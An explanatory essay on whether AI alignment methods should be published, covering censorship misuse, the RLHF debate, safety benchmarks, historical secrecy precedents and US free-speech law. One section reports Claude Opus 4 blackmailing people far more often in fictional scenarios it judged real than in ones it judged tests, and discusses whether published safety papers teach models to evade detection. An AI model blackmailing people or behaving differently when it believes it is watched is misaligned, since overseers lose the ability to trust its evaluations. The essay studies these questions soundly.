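In *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that governments and companies already use alignment methods for censorship (withholding information) and manipulation (distorting what users believe). The paper won the outstanding position paper award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, according to LMU Munich's *ICML 2026* (2026).

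All alignment changes a model's answers, so Ball and Hackemann need a test for misuse. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who cannot see or contest the decision. The second condition is loose and might cover a company that trains its chatbot to recommend its own products, but most of their cases fall under the first.

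### How far the cases depend on published methods

The last column of this table is a judgement about each case, which Ball and Hackemann do not make themselves.

| Case | How it worked | Need for a published alignment recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies remove "problematic" text before pretraining | Keyword lists and other filters | Very little; censors used keyword lists long before language models |
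| Western models censor themselves when users write in simplified Chinese | Nobody intended it; the available Chinese text already reflects state censorship | None |
| Chinese models decline political questions | Post-training on prompts the model must refuse | Some |
| Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, moves towards his political views | Apparently, changes to the system prompt, a hidden set of instructions placed before each conversation | None directly |
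| The Chinese model Yi-large replaces an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal | Presumably, a filter that checks finished answers | Little or none |

The refusal training is the best evidence for their argument. China's internet regulator reportedly makes developers prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, and about half concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. That is at most about 5,000 political refusals, while the Apertus training data contains about 16,000 refusals of dangerous requests. Any company that can fine-tune a model can manage this. Chinese developers also invent methods, such as DeepSeek's GRPO.

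Alignment training contributed indirectly to the Grok case, because a model that had never learned to follow instructions would not have followed the new prompt. But any useful chatbot has learned to follow instructions. The episode also shows how crude control by prompt can be, since Grok praised Hitler after it was instructed to be more "politically incorrect".

These cases show that people misuse alignment methods, but not that publication made the misuse possible. Ball and Hackemann concentrate on governments that can give orders to developers and companies that train their own models, both of which can hire the engineers they need. They say less about groups that fine-tune other people's models, because they think these groups have limited resources and reach. Resources are now a smaller obstacle, since the Apertus charter stage cost under $800 in computing. Ball and Hackemann also cite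 reports of state intervention or politically aligned national models in Vietnam, Belarus and Iran, among other countries. A small state of this kind could apply a published recipe to an open model, and would gain more from the recipe than China does. Withholding the next variant would still not stop such a state, because DPO and ordinary fine-tuning are already public.

A method that makes safeguards last longer could matter more. People who prioritize freedom of information sometimes value jailbreaks for the same reason they value VPNs, which let people in repressive countries reach blocked websites. Users of an open model can fine-tune away political refusals as easily as any others. If a developer filtered every mention of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre out of the pretraining data, fine-tuning away the refusals would not restore that knowledge. Someone outside China could easily supply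 the missing history, since accounts of the massacre are much easier to find than good data on dangerous biology, but this would be harder inside China.

None of Ball and Hackemann's recommendations involves keeping methods secret. They want developers to disclose their alignment policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors. They also want tests for censorship and political bias that cover many countries and work without the developer's cooperation, because the state is sometimes responsible. They favour competition between models, so that users can go elsewhere, and want researchers to write more seriously about how others might misuse their work. They reject a halt to alignment research, since badly aligned models also hurt people.

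The tests will need careful design. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) uses political censorship in Chinese models to argue that counting refusals misses an important step, in which a model goes from recognising a sensitive concept to choosing how to respond. For example, a refusal count would miss censorship by a model that recites the official line instead of refusing.

### The dispute over human feedback

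Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the older preference training method that DPO simplified. Paul Christiano led the 2017 paper that introduced it for modern AI systems, hoping to make AI safer. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, and some people who worry about AI now think the research did more harm than good.

Christiano answered them in 2023 with *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have tried the basic solution and seen where it fails. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need the same ingredients. He also thought others would soon have developed RLHF anyway, and that holding it back would have led to faster, more abrupt progress later. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought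 powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He didn't claim that all RLHF research is good for safety.

One critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the much less successful GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano at first found this figure unreasonable, but accepted it after learning that the critic was counting all AI investment in 2023. The critic put that total at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was only 2–5% of it. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by 1 to 4 weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go towards more dangerous work and worried about a race between Microsoft and Google. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which implies that RLHF itself sped up powerful AI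 by at least 4 to 8 weeks.

Nobody measured any of this. The main disagreement is over whether OpenAI could have built a similar product without RLHF. Christiano thought supervised fine-tuning on good conversations would have worked nearly as well. The critic pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was abusive to users in early 2023 and, in his view, not commercially viable. Sydney would be good evidence if Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but that claim rested on an outsider's guess.

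Most of the harm the critic describes came from a product that OpenAI could have launched without publishing anything. He also remarked that before ChatGPT, Anthropic was the only other lab focused on capabilities that had set up RLHF, and much of its staff came from the same group of people. If that is right, several years of published papers did less to spread the method than ChatGPT's commercial success did.

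### Safety scores that rise with capability

If alignment work also makes models more capable, researchers need a way to tell whether alignment or capability has improved. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether common safety tests can do this. The title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

They took 26 chat models and 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put every test on the same scale and combined the results into one capability score per model:

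$$c_i = \sum_j w_j B_{ij}$$

Here $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled result on test $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that test. The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of results that varies most across models. This one score captured about 71% of the variation in the results.

They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. Without ties, the formula is

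$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Suppose five models have the same order on both lists, except that the top two swap places. The squared differences add up to 2, so $\rho$ is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. Identical rankings give 100% and reversed ones give −100%.

The table shows some of the results, with every test scored so that higher means safer.

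| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
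| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists them | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing" found that scores on around half of the safety tests it examined closely tracked capability. A developer who reports that a new recipe raised a model's MT-Bench score has therefore given little evidence that the model is safer. On some other tests, scores worsened as capability rose, because more capable models were more likely to flatter users and knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

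These correlations don't show causation. Newer models are usually more capable and have usually had more safety training, so the two can rise together even if neither affects the other. Testing one model before and after applying a recipe is a better way to judge that recipe. Ren and colleagues warn that later work often drops such controls, and they recommend designing tests on which greater capability alone can't raise a model's score.

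Later results are mixed. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, measured general knowledge in about 20 models from 2024 and 2025. Models that knew more completed more tasks (a correlation of 60%) but were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−44%). Knowledge had almost no relation to resisting jailbreaks (8%). When Wang and colleagues roughly doubled the number of models, the correlation moved to −16% for avoiding blackmail and leaks and to 34% for resisting jailbreaks, though chance could explain both changes. Models with similar knowledge scores also differed in safety between developers, which suggests that training choices matter.

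*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 tests and notes that in several of them, more capable models were easier to attack or more likely to misbehave. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models handle human rights in everyday situations, Claude Opus 4.8 scored slightly lower on avoiding harm than the less capable Sonnet 4.6. *LPS-Bench* (2026) suggests that more capable models are safer when operating a computer, although it leaves out runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task. More capable models aren't reliably safer, so it matters how many people can work on alignment.

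### What outsiders have gained from openness

Wang and colleagues, five independent researchers, also provide a good example of an outside check. In R-Judge, one of the tests they examined, a model labels recorded agent sessions as safe or unsafe. R-Judge ranks models by F1, which combines the share of unsafe sessions a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Because 52.7% of the sessions are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower. Wang and colleagues could run the test and discover this because its makers had published the data and the scoring method.

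Outsiders need the same access to check a training recipe. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, a summary of a 2023 paper, argued that disclosing training details would help auditors spot risks and researchers track progress. With Apertus 1.5, for example, anyone who suspects the judge model caused the sharp rise in refusals can rerun preference training with a different judge for about $3,500.

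Publication also lets groups use safety training methods they would have struggled to invent. The Apertus team took DPO, its main alignment method, from researchers at Stanford. SDPO is a weaker example because one of its developers, Frederike Lübeck, also contributed to Apertus.

The Apertus team includes values among the things an open project should publish. Xu and colleagues want the principles behind a model's behaviour to be public documents instead of internal policy. A published charter doesn't prove that a model follows it, but the 8B model from before the charter stage is also public, so a sceptic can compare the two versions or repeat the stage. A propagandist could start from the same earlier model with a different document, and would have no reason to publish it. Openness won't expose the propagandist, but it gives users an alternative whose values they can read and change.

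Some published methods have also led to further research. In 2022 Anthropic described Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and the results become training data. The Apertus charter stage uses the same basic idea. If Anthropic had not published the idea, others might well have found it, but probably later.

### Safety research that stays inside companies

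Much safety research never reaches outsiders. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that the company had not published much of its safety work. Often the reason is harmless, since writing a paper takes time and many results are minor. Anthropic researchers have said they are largely free to publish but have to weigh the benefit against the effort.

Companies also have less innocent reasons to withhold results. A safer model is easier to sell to businesses, so a company may want to keep a good safety method from its rivals. Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that self-driving car companies held back crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. Bad publicity also deters publication. After Anthropic published experiments in which Claude blackmailed people, some news coverage treated this as a fault of Claude in particular. A former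 OpenAI policy researcher said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Stricter vetting of papers, as at Google DeepMind, can delay safety work along with other research.

Withholding a safety result is most defensible when the result would also help developers make models more capable. Otherwise, withholding it wastes other developers' effort. If one company discovers that a common training step makes models hide their mistakes and tells nobody, every other developer may have to discover this separately, perhaps after releasing a model.

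Sharing between companies is a possible compromise. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the first participants were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

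- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data;
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model;
- dangerous capabilities, for example in biology or hacking.

Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for instance to generate training data that fixes a known weakness. By February 2026 members had shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum reports that this made members' models safer, but gives too little detail for outsiders to judge by how much.

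The agreement does less for alignment recipes. It clearly covers a jailbreak that defeats a company's safety training, but it may not cover a better way to do the training. Private sharing removes a company's fear of bad headlines but not its commercial reason to withhold a recipe, since the recipients are its main competitors. Private sharing is also an odd way to handle a recipe that raises capability, because it would give the recipe to the companies best able to exploit it. The rules forbid those companies to exploit what they receive, but can't make their engineers forget it.

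University projects such as Apertus are outside the arrangement. The Forum plans to bring in other companies, starting with frontier developers, and to share tools that are too sensitive to publish. A trusted intermediary could go further by deciding which details are safe to share and with whom. The disclosure ladder's controlled-access level would similarly share details with vetted outsiders.

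### Whether published research teaches models to evade it

Another objection to publishing safety research is that future models may learn from it. Developers train new models on text from the internet, which includes papers on how earlier models misbehaved and how researchers caught them. *When Publishing Safety Research Makes AI More Dangerous* argues that these papers show future models how to avoid detection.

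Its main evidence comes from Anthropic's blackmail experiments. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 6.5% of cases when it stated that it was being tested, and in 55.1% when it stated that the situation was real. The difference is worrying because it means tests can make a model look safer than it is. But it doesn't show where the model learned to recognise a test. The model may have noticed that the scenario was implausible, which requires no knowledge of safety papers. The comparison also relies on the model's own statements, and the scenarios that led to them may have differed in other ways.

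A better experiment would train two otherwise identical models, one with safety papers in its pretraining data and one without, and compare their behavior on tests that neither was trained on. The filtering that kept dangerous biology out of small models could be adapted for this. If the papers affected behavior, developers could leave them out of the training data and people could still read them. Filtering would be less reliable for ideas that had spread into news stories and forum discussions.

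Publishing test questions is a bigger concern than publishing alignment recipes, because a model trained on the questions can learn the expected answers. Researchers can keep some questions private and still publish their training methods.

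## Whether publication of methods can be restricted in practice and in law

Governments have kept some scientific knowledge secret for decades, mostly where few people had it and using it took rare materials or large factories. Most post-training methods meet neither condition. In the United States, a ban on publishing them would also probably violate the constitutional right to free speech. A licensing rule for weights would have a better chance in court. Briefly delaying publication of a few unusually dangerous methods is more realistic, but it would depend heavily on researchers, journals and funders agreeing to it.

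### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a way to judge whether publishing research would increase or reduce deliberate misuse. In the paper, an attacker is anyone who would use the knowledge for harm, and a defender is anyone who would use it to prevent harm.

Publication doesn't help attackers who would have learned the same thing anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from other attackers. Attackers also have to be able to use what they read, which depends on whether they follow and understand research, what else they need (such as money, equipment or unwritten skills), and whether they can use defensive knowledge to attack. For example, the team behind Grover, a 2019 model that wrote fake news articles, also built a detector for them. Fakes that got past the detector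 were harder to detect later, so a forger with a copy of it could have used it to select those fakes.

The same questions apply to defenders, who may already know about a problem or be unable to act on what they read. Three more factors determine how much publication helps them:

- how many more people would start working on a solution;
- whether an effective solution exists;
- how hard it is to get the solution to everyone who needs it.

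Software often does well on all three, but social habits do badly. For example, people identify one another by voice, and criminals once exploited this by using AI to imitate a chief executive over the phone. Nobody can change that habit by sending out an update.

Publication matters most to people who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe add that each part of a release helps a different group. The scientific idea helps experts who had almost found it, the code helps people with less skill, and the weights help people who can't afford the training.

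Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If ten laboratories all follow that argument, all ten publish. They suggest that researchers instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. That is a good question for a regulator who can bind the whole field, but a laboratory acting alone has to consider what others will do, because withholding a method achieves little if a rival publishes it next month.

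"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) tentatively concludes that publishing AI research does less for security than publishing software flaws, and that it does more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases. But the paper leaves out benefits unrelated to security and deals mainly with deliberate misuse. Developers often use an alignment recipe to prevent harm that nobody intended, so the paper's framework understates the value of publishing one.

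### Nuclear physics

In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues outside Germany to stop publishing on nuclear chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the effort stalled until 1940, when American physicists began holding back papers. Several of these papers, written in 1941 about plutonium, did not appear until 1946.

One of the withheld results may have mattered a great deal. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes a history of government secrecy on an American measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. The correct figure might have changed their programme, though that alone would not have given them a bomb. Withholding papers also gave the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov a clue. In 1942 he noticed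 that American and British journals no longer carried papers on fission, concluded that the physicists who used to write them were working on a weapon, and wrote to Stalin.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made wartime nuclear secrecy permanent. Information about the design of nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning the law treats it as classified from the moment anyone produces it, even outside the government. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and there are no well-known reports of any other group acquiring one. Secrecy is only part of the reason they haven't spread further, because a bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make.

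The case for keeping uranium enrichment research secret was still strong, since defenders had little use for it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publishing it in the 1960s would have made it easier for India and Pakistan to destroy each other's cities, but wouldn't have helped anyone build better bunkers. For a training recipe, the closest equivalent of enriched uranium is a capable model, which anyone can download.

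### The H5N1 influenza papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December an American advisory board, the NSABB, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The board had no power to enforce this, but the journals waited. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a pause in such experiments, which was planned for 60 days but lasted a year.

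The plan was to give the missing details to public health officials and scientists who needed them, but nobody found a workable way to decide who qualified and keep the details from spreading. After seeing revised papers, the board reversed its advice in March 2012, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Kawaoka's paper appeared in full about four months after the board's first recommendation, and Fouchier's after about six. Nobody is known to have misused them since, but this is weak evidence that publication was safe, because an attacker would also need a well-equipped laboratory and considerable skill.

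American policy has since focused on deciding which experiments to fund, before there is anything to publish. Rules introduced in 2012 required agencies to review certain federally funded experiments on dangerous pathogens. An executive order of 5 May 2025 suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" (roughly, work that makes a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread). The order gave officials 120 days to replace the existing policy, but they missed the deadline. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

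Funding conditions work fairly well in biology because many laboratories depend on government grants. In AI, they would apply to university research but not to companies that fund their own research. The trouble with sharing the H5N1 details could also recur at the disclosure ladder's controlled-access level, which needs a trusted way to select readers before a dangerous result appears.

### Cryptography

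Public-key encryption lets people communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key. British intelligence developed its main ideas between 1970 and 1974 and kept them secret until 1997. American academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977, so secrecy delayed public knowledge by only a few years.

The American government also tried to limit the spread of encryption by requiring licences to export it, because it worried that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would hide their messages from American intelligence. The rules became hard to defend as knowledge of encryption spread. By the late 1990s, exporting encryption source code required a licence if the code was on a floppy disk but not if it was printed on paper, although the government reserved the right to restrict print that a computer could easily scan. In January 2000 the government largely stopped requiring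 licences for publicly available encryption code.

Whether publishing encryption methods helped attackers or defenders depended on who was judging. An intelligence agency saw strong encryption as help for its targets, while banks and ordinary users saw it as protection. Publishing alignment recipes raises the same problem, since censors can use them too.

### Software vulnerabilities

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives a program's maker 90 days to release a fix and then publishes the details of the flaw. The deadline pressures the maker to act, and publication lets other programmers learn from the mistake.

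Shevlane and Dafoe explain that disclosing software flaws works because a programmer can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and many users receive it automatically. Attackers can also often find the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret offers limited protection. Researchers have applied the same reasoning to AI, sometimes too quickly. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped replicate GPT-2, argued that OpenAI's delay was excessive because delays for software flaws were often only about a month.

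The comparison fails when a weakness is hard to repair. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks with ones that have no master key, and locksmiths accused the researcher of being irresponsible. A weakness in an open model is more like a weak lock than a software flaw, because nobody can repair the copies people already have.

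The table compares the four precedents and two kinds of training recipe on the framework's main factors. The entries for the recipes are judgements based on the evidence so far.

| Knowledge | Could attackers discover it themselves? | What else would they need? | Can defenders remove the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon design in the 1940s | Only a few governments could | Enriched uranium or plutonium | No |
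| H5N1 mutations | A few expert laboratories could | A laboratory and considerable skill | Partly, with surveillance and vaccines |
| Strong encryption | Yes, within years | A computer | Spies had no general remedy |
| A software flaw | Often | Sometimes only a short program | Usually, within weeks |
| An ordinary alignment recipe | They already have close substitutes | An open model and a modest budget | The recipe adds little danger to remove |
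| A self-improvement method that works on any open model | Possibly within months | An open model and GPUs | Not in copies already downloaded |

The case in the last row shares some of the features that justified nuclear secrecy, notably the lack of a good defence. But a government couldn't rely on scarce materials to keep people from using the method, so it would have to rely almost entirely on secrecy.

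### How inspectors could detect banned research

The most thorough study of enforcement is Scher's catalogue of 28 mechanisms for checking that countries have stopped forbidden AI research. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for watching known organisations, five for monitoring chips, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher ranks them informally by cost and benefit, without estimating prices. The table lists some of the more important ones.

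| Mechanism | Precedent | Cost or difficulty | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting and paying whistleblowers | The US financial regulator has paid informants over $2 billion since 2010 | Low | Someone inside has to talk |
| Short-notice inspections | The Chemical Weapons Convention allows them, but no country has ever demanded one | Needs international agreement | Inspectors must know where to look |
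| Full-time auditors inside companies | US nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since 1978 | Staff, and access to trade secrets | Doesn't reach undeclared projects |
| AI systems that check all research code | Tools that look for bugs and security flaws | Inspectors must confirm that every check takes place | Staff can write code elsewhere or fool the checker |
| Checking large training runs for new methods | No close one | Requires monitored chips | Misses small, secret clusters |
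| Checking what people ask AI models to do | Companies already screen for other misuse | Must cover nearly all relevant chips | Users can disguise research |

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Researchers can develop many new methods on a handful of chips, and Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster that small. An illegal project would find it harder to use its discoveries on a large scale, because inspectors could see the big clusters and reject training runs with unfamiliar methods. These inspections don't help with post-training that takes little compute, because it doesn't need a big cluster.

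For now, people are easier to track than chips. Scher estimates the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI at very roughly tens of thousands. Tracking will become harder as AI systems do more of the research, because they are easier to copy and hide than people. However, monitoring AI systems closely would raise fewer objections about privacy and civil rights than monitoring people.

A rule covering only publication would need much less of this machinery. Officials could find many violations by reading papers and code online, but by then others could have copied the method. To act earlier, they would have to review papers before publication.

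### Reviewing papers before they appear

Under Scher's proposal, organisations and researchers likely to produce dangerous results would submit them to the authorities before publishing them, and software would do some of the checking. Scher cites two American precedents, the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The second lets the government block the publication of patent applications that threaten national security.

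AI research produces far more papers than nuclear weapons research ever did. AI researchers usually post their work on arXiv, which hosts papers from many sciences before peer review. It received over 42,000 submissions across all fields in October 2026.

This rough estimate of the work involved in general review uses invented shares, times and error rates. Suppose that one submission in ten described a training method, and that an expert needed four hours to assess each one. Reviewers would have about 4,200 papers to assess each month, which would take 17,000 hours, or about 105 full-time experts. A government could afford that, though many of the people qualified to do the work already have well-paid jobs at AI companies.

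Mistakes would be a bigger problem than cost. Suppose four of those 4,200 papers were dangerous, and reviewers caught 90% of dangerous papers and wrongly stopped 2% of harmless ones. They would stop about 84 harmless papers to catch three or four dangerous ones. Reviewing only the few organisations most likely to produce powerful methods, as Scher suggests, would stop fewer harmless papers but miss discoveries made elsewhere.

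A 30-day review could also have delayed SDPO until after a closely related method was public. Researchers who disliked the system could avoid review by posting a method on a personal website, sharing the code online or describing it to friends abroad. Review would therefore work best with authors who mostly want to comply, such as university researchers and large companies.

### Stopping copies of weights

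Before release, weights are easier to keep secret than methods. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while the core of a recipe may fit on a page. A company can store the weights on a few servers, limit who has access and cap outgoing data, but it can't make an employee who moves to a competitor forget a method.

After release, most of this advantage disappears. Although Meta restricted downloads of its first LLaMA model, the weights became public within a week. A hosting site can delete a known file and recognise exact copies by a digital fingerprint, but a small change to the weights changes the fingerprint and leaves the model working almost as before.

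Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Hosting sites and cloud companies are obvious candidates, at least for very large models. Methods offer fewer chokepoints, but a government could restrict access to the equipment that some of them require.

### Bernstein's encryption case

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech". Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which stops people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. The best-known case on how this rule applies to computer code involved Daniel Bernstein, who developed an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley.

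Bernstein described Snuffle in an academic paper, in source code, and in English instructions that translated the code almost word for word. The State Department classed Snuffle as a munition and told him that exporting any of the three required a licence. Under the rules, posting something online could count as exporting it. Bernstein sued in February 1995, and that June the department said he could publish the paper freely after all.

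Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code counts as speech, and in December that the licensing rules for encryption were an unconstitutional prior restraint, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government had meanwhile moved control of most encryption to the Commerce Department, which wrote new rules, and Patel struck those down in August 1997. A Ninth Circuit panel upheld her judgment two to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* on 6 May 1999.

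The government had argued that source code differs from blueprints, recipes and how-to manuals because it can directly control a computer. The majority answered that people write source code partly for other people to read, and that a computer can't run it until another program translates it into object code. More importantly, the majority said, speech doesn't lose its protection just because it also does something useful. Otherwise the government could censor spoken words once computers could respond to spoken commands. The majority thought the English instructions had, if anything, a stronger claim to protection than the code.

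This reasoning applies well to training recipes. The Snuffle code was less than four printed pages long and couldn't encrypt anything until the user added a separate mathematical function. A training recipe is similarly useless without a model.

The majority also objected to the licensing procedure. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy, and no more specific standard limited their discretion. They had 90 days to decide or refer the case to the president, who had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

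The victory lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit's active judges withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). That rehearing never happened. The government loosened its rules again in January 2000, and in April the court sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but Patel ruled in July 2003 that he no longer had standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to sue. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) says the government escaped by easing its rules whenever a court seemed ready to strike them down, and by promising not to prosecute people the rules still technically covered.

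The panel's opinion is therefore influential but does not bind any court. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a 'Right to Compute'?* notes that the appeal courts for the Second and Sixth Circuits have also held that computer code can have First Amendment protection. But in 2001 the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting code that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the code did, not at any idea it expressed.

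### What a ban on research papers would have to prove

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write, read and discuss them. Courts might protect a company's algorithms less than a university's, since academic freedom would be less at stake. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), a revised version of their study, says only that algorithms may have "some degree of protection". MIRI, which supervised the work, calls it a starting point and says the subject is outside its expertise.

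If a government classified AI research and stopped private researchers from publishing it, Mark and Scher expect courts to treat this as a classic prior restraint, which courts presume is unconstitutional. The usual national security test comes from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices wrote that the government must show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

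The government has once met a test of this kind for weapons research. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge blocked it, reasoning that free speech would not survive a nuclear war. About six months later a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court ever ruled on the ban. Mark and Scher point out that the government had direct evidence of what such bombs could do, whereas much of the danger from AI is still a prediction.

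The government would find it much harder to justify banning publication of a new training method. Before the method could cause a disaster, someone would have to obtain a suitable model, train it successfully, decide to misuse it and carry out the plan. Each step makes the damage less certain and less direct. A risk calculation like the one in the invented example might support withholding a method that had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. But the constitutional test requires something close to certainty, so a court could strike down a ban even if the calculation was right.

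Ordinary alignment recipes fall far short of meeting the test. A complete recipe for giving a model one specific weapons skill, together with the data, would come closer to meeting it.

The government has other options that raise fewer constitutional problems:

- It can classify research that it carries out itself or pays contractors to do in secret.
- It can attach conditions to grants, as it does for risky biology, although the First Amendment limits these conditions too.
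- It can ask companies and journals to delay publication voluntarily.
- It can regulate large training runs instead of papers.

A rule about training runs would restrict using a method but not describing it, so courts would probably be more lenient toward it. The draft international agreement's list of approved methods for large runs is one such rule. However, such rules would be hard to apply to a run as small as the Apertus charter stage.

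### Whether weights count as speech

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights. Engineers don't use billions of numbers to explain ideas to one another, and nobody can read weights the way they would read a program. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and write that the Ninth Circuit refused to treat object code as speech. But the panel in Bernstein's case said in a footnote that it had "no opinion" on object code, because the case didn't involve any. The comparison may still be good, but the case doesn't settle whether object code is speech.

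Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights mainly instruct a machine, while people use source code to express ideas. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a law against distributing dangerous weights would target what they enable, not what they express. Courts have repeatedly upheld such laws, even for source code.

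Others disagree. Another essay in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expressive activity and have a strong claim to be "pure speech". Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which allows only restrictions narrowly tailored to serve a compelling government interest. CDT (2024), a civil liberties group, was more cautious in its comments to the NTIA, warning that the government might have to tailor any rules on open models to comply with the First Amendment.

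The argument that weights are machine instructions seems stronger, at least for the bare file. Researchers study weights to learn how models work, as biologists study virus samples, but being studied doesn't make either one a statement. The "pure speech" argument is stronger when a rule concerns what the model may say. If the government refused to let a developer release weights because the model criticised the president, the government would be restricting opinions, whatever the legal status of the file.

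The table applies these arguments to the parts of a release like Apertus 1.5. No court has ruled on most of them.

| Part | Closest comparison | Likely protection in US courts |
|---|---|---|
| Paper describing the method | Bernstein's paper and English instructions | Strong |
| Charter of values | An essay on ethics or politics | Strong |
| Training code | Bernstein's source code | Substantial, but a law aimed at what the code does may survive |
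| Training data | A collection of texts | Often strong, with exceptions for illegal material |
| Weights | Object code | Disputed, and probably weaker |

American law would therefore tend to favour controlling weights and leaving methods open, for reasons that have little to do with risk. A method could be more dangerous than any existing model and still have stronger legal protection because people can read it.

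### Licensing weights with free-speech safeguards

Even a licence for weights could fail in court. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government a narrow path to regulating open models. Speech issues aside, Mark and Scher expect that Congress would have to pass a new law, because courts no longer let agencies claim major new powers from old, vaguely worded laws.

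In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) proposed in October that the government stop waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech. Under the proposal, any licensing system should include First Amendment protections from the start so that it can survive either ruling.

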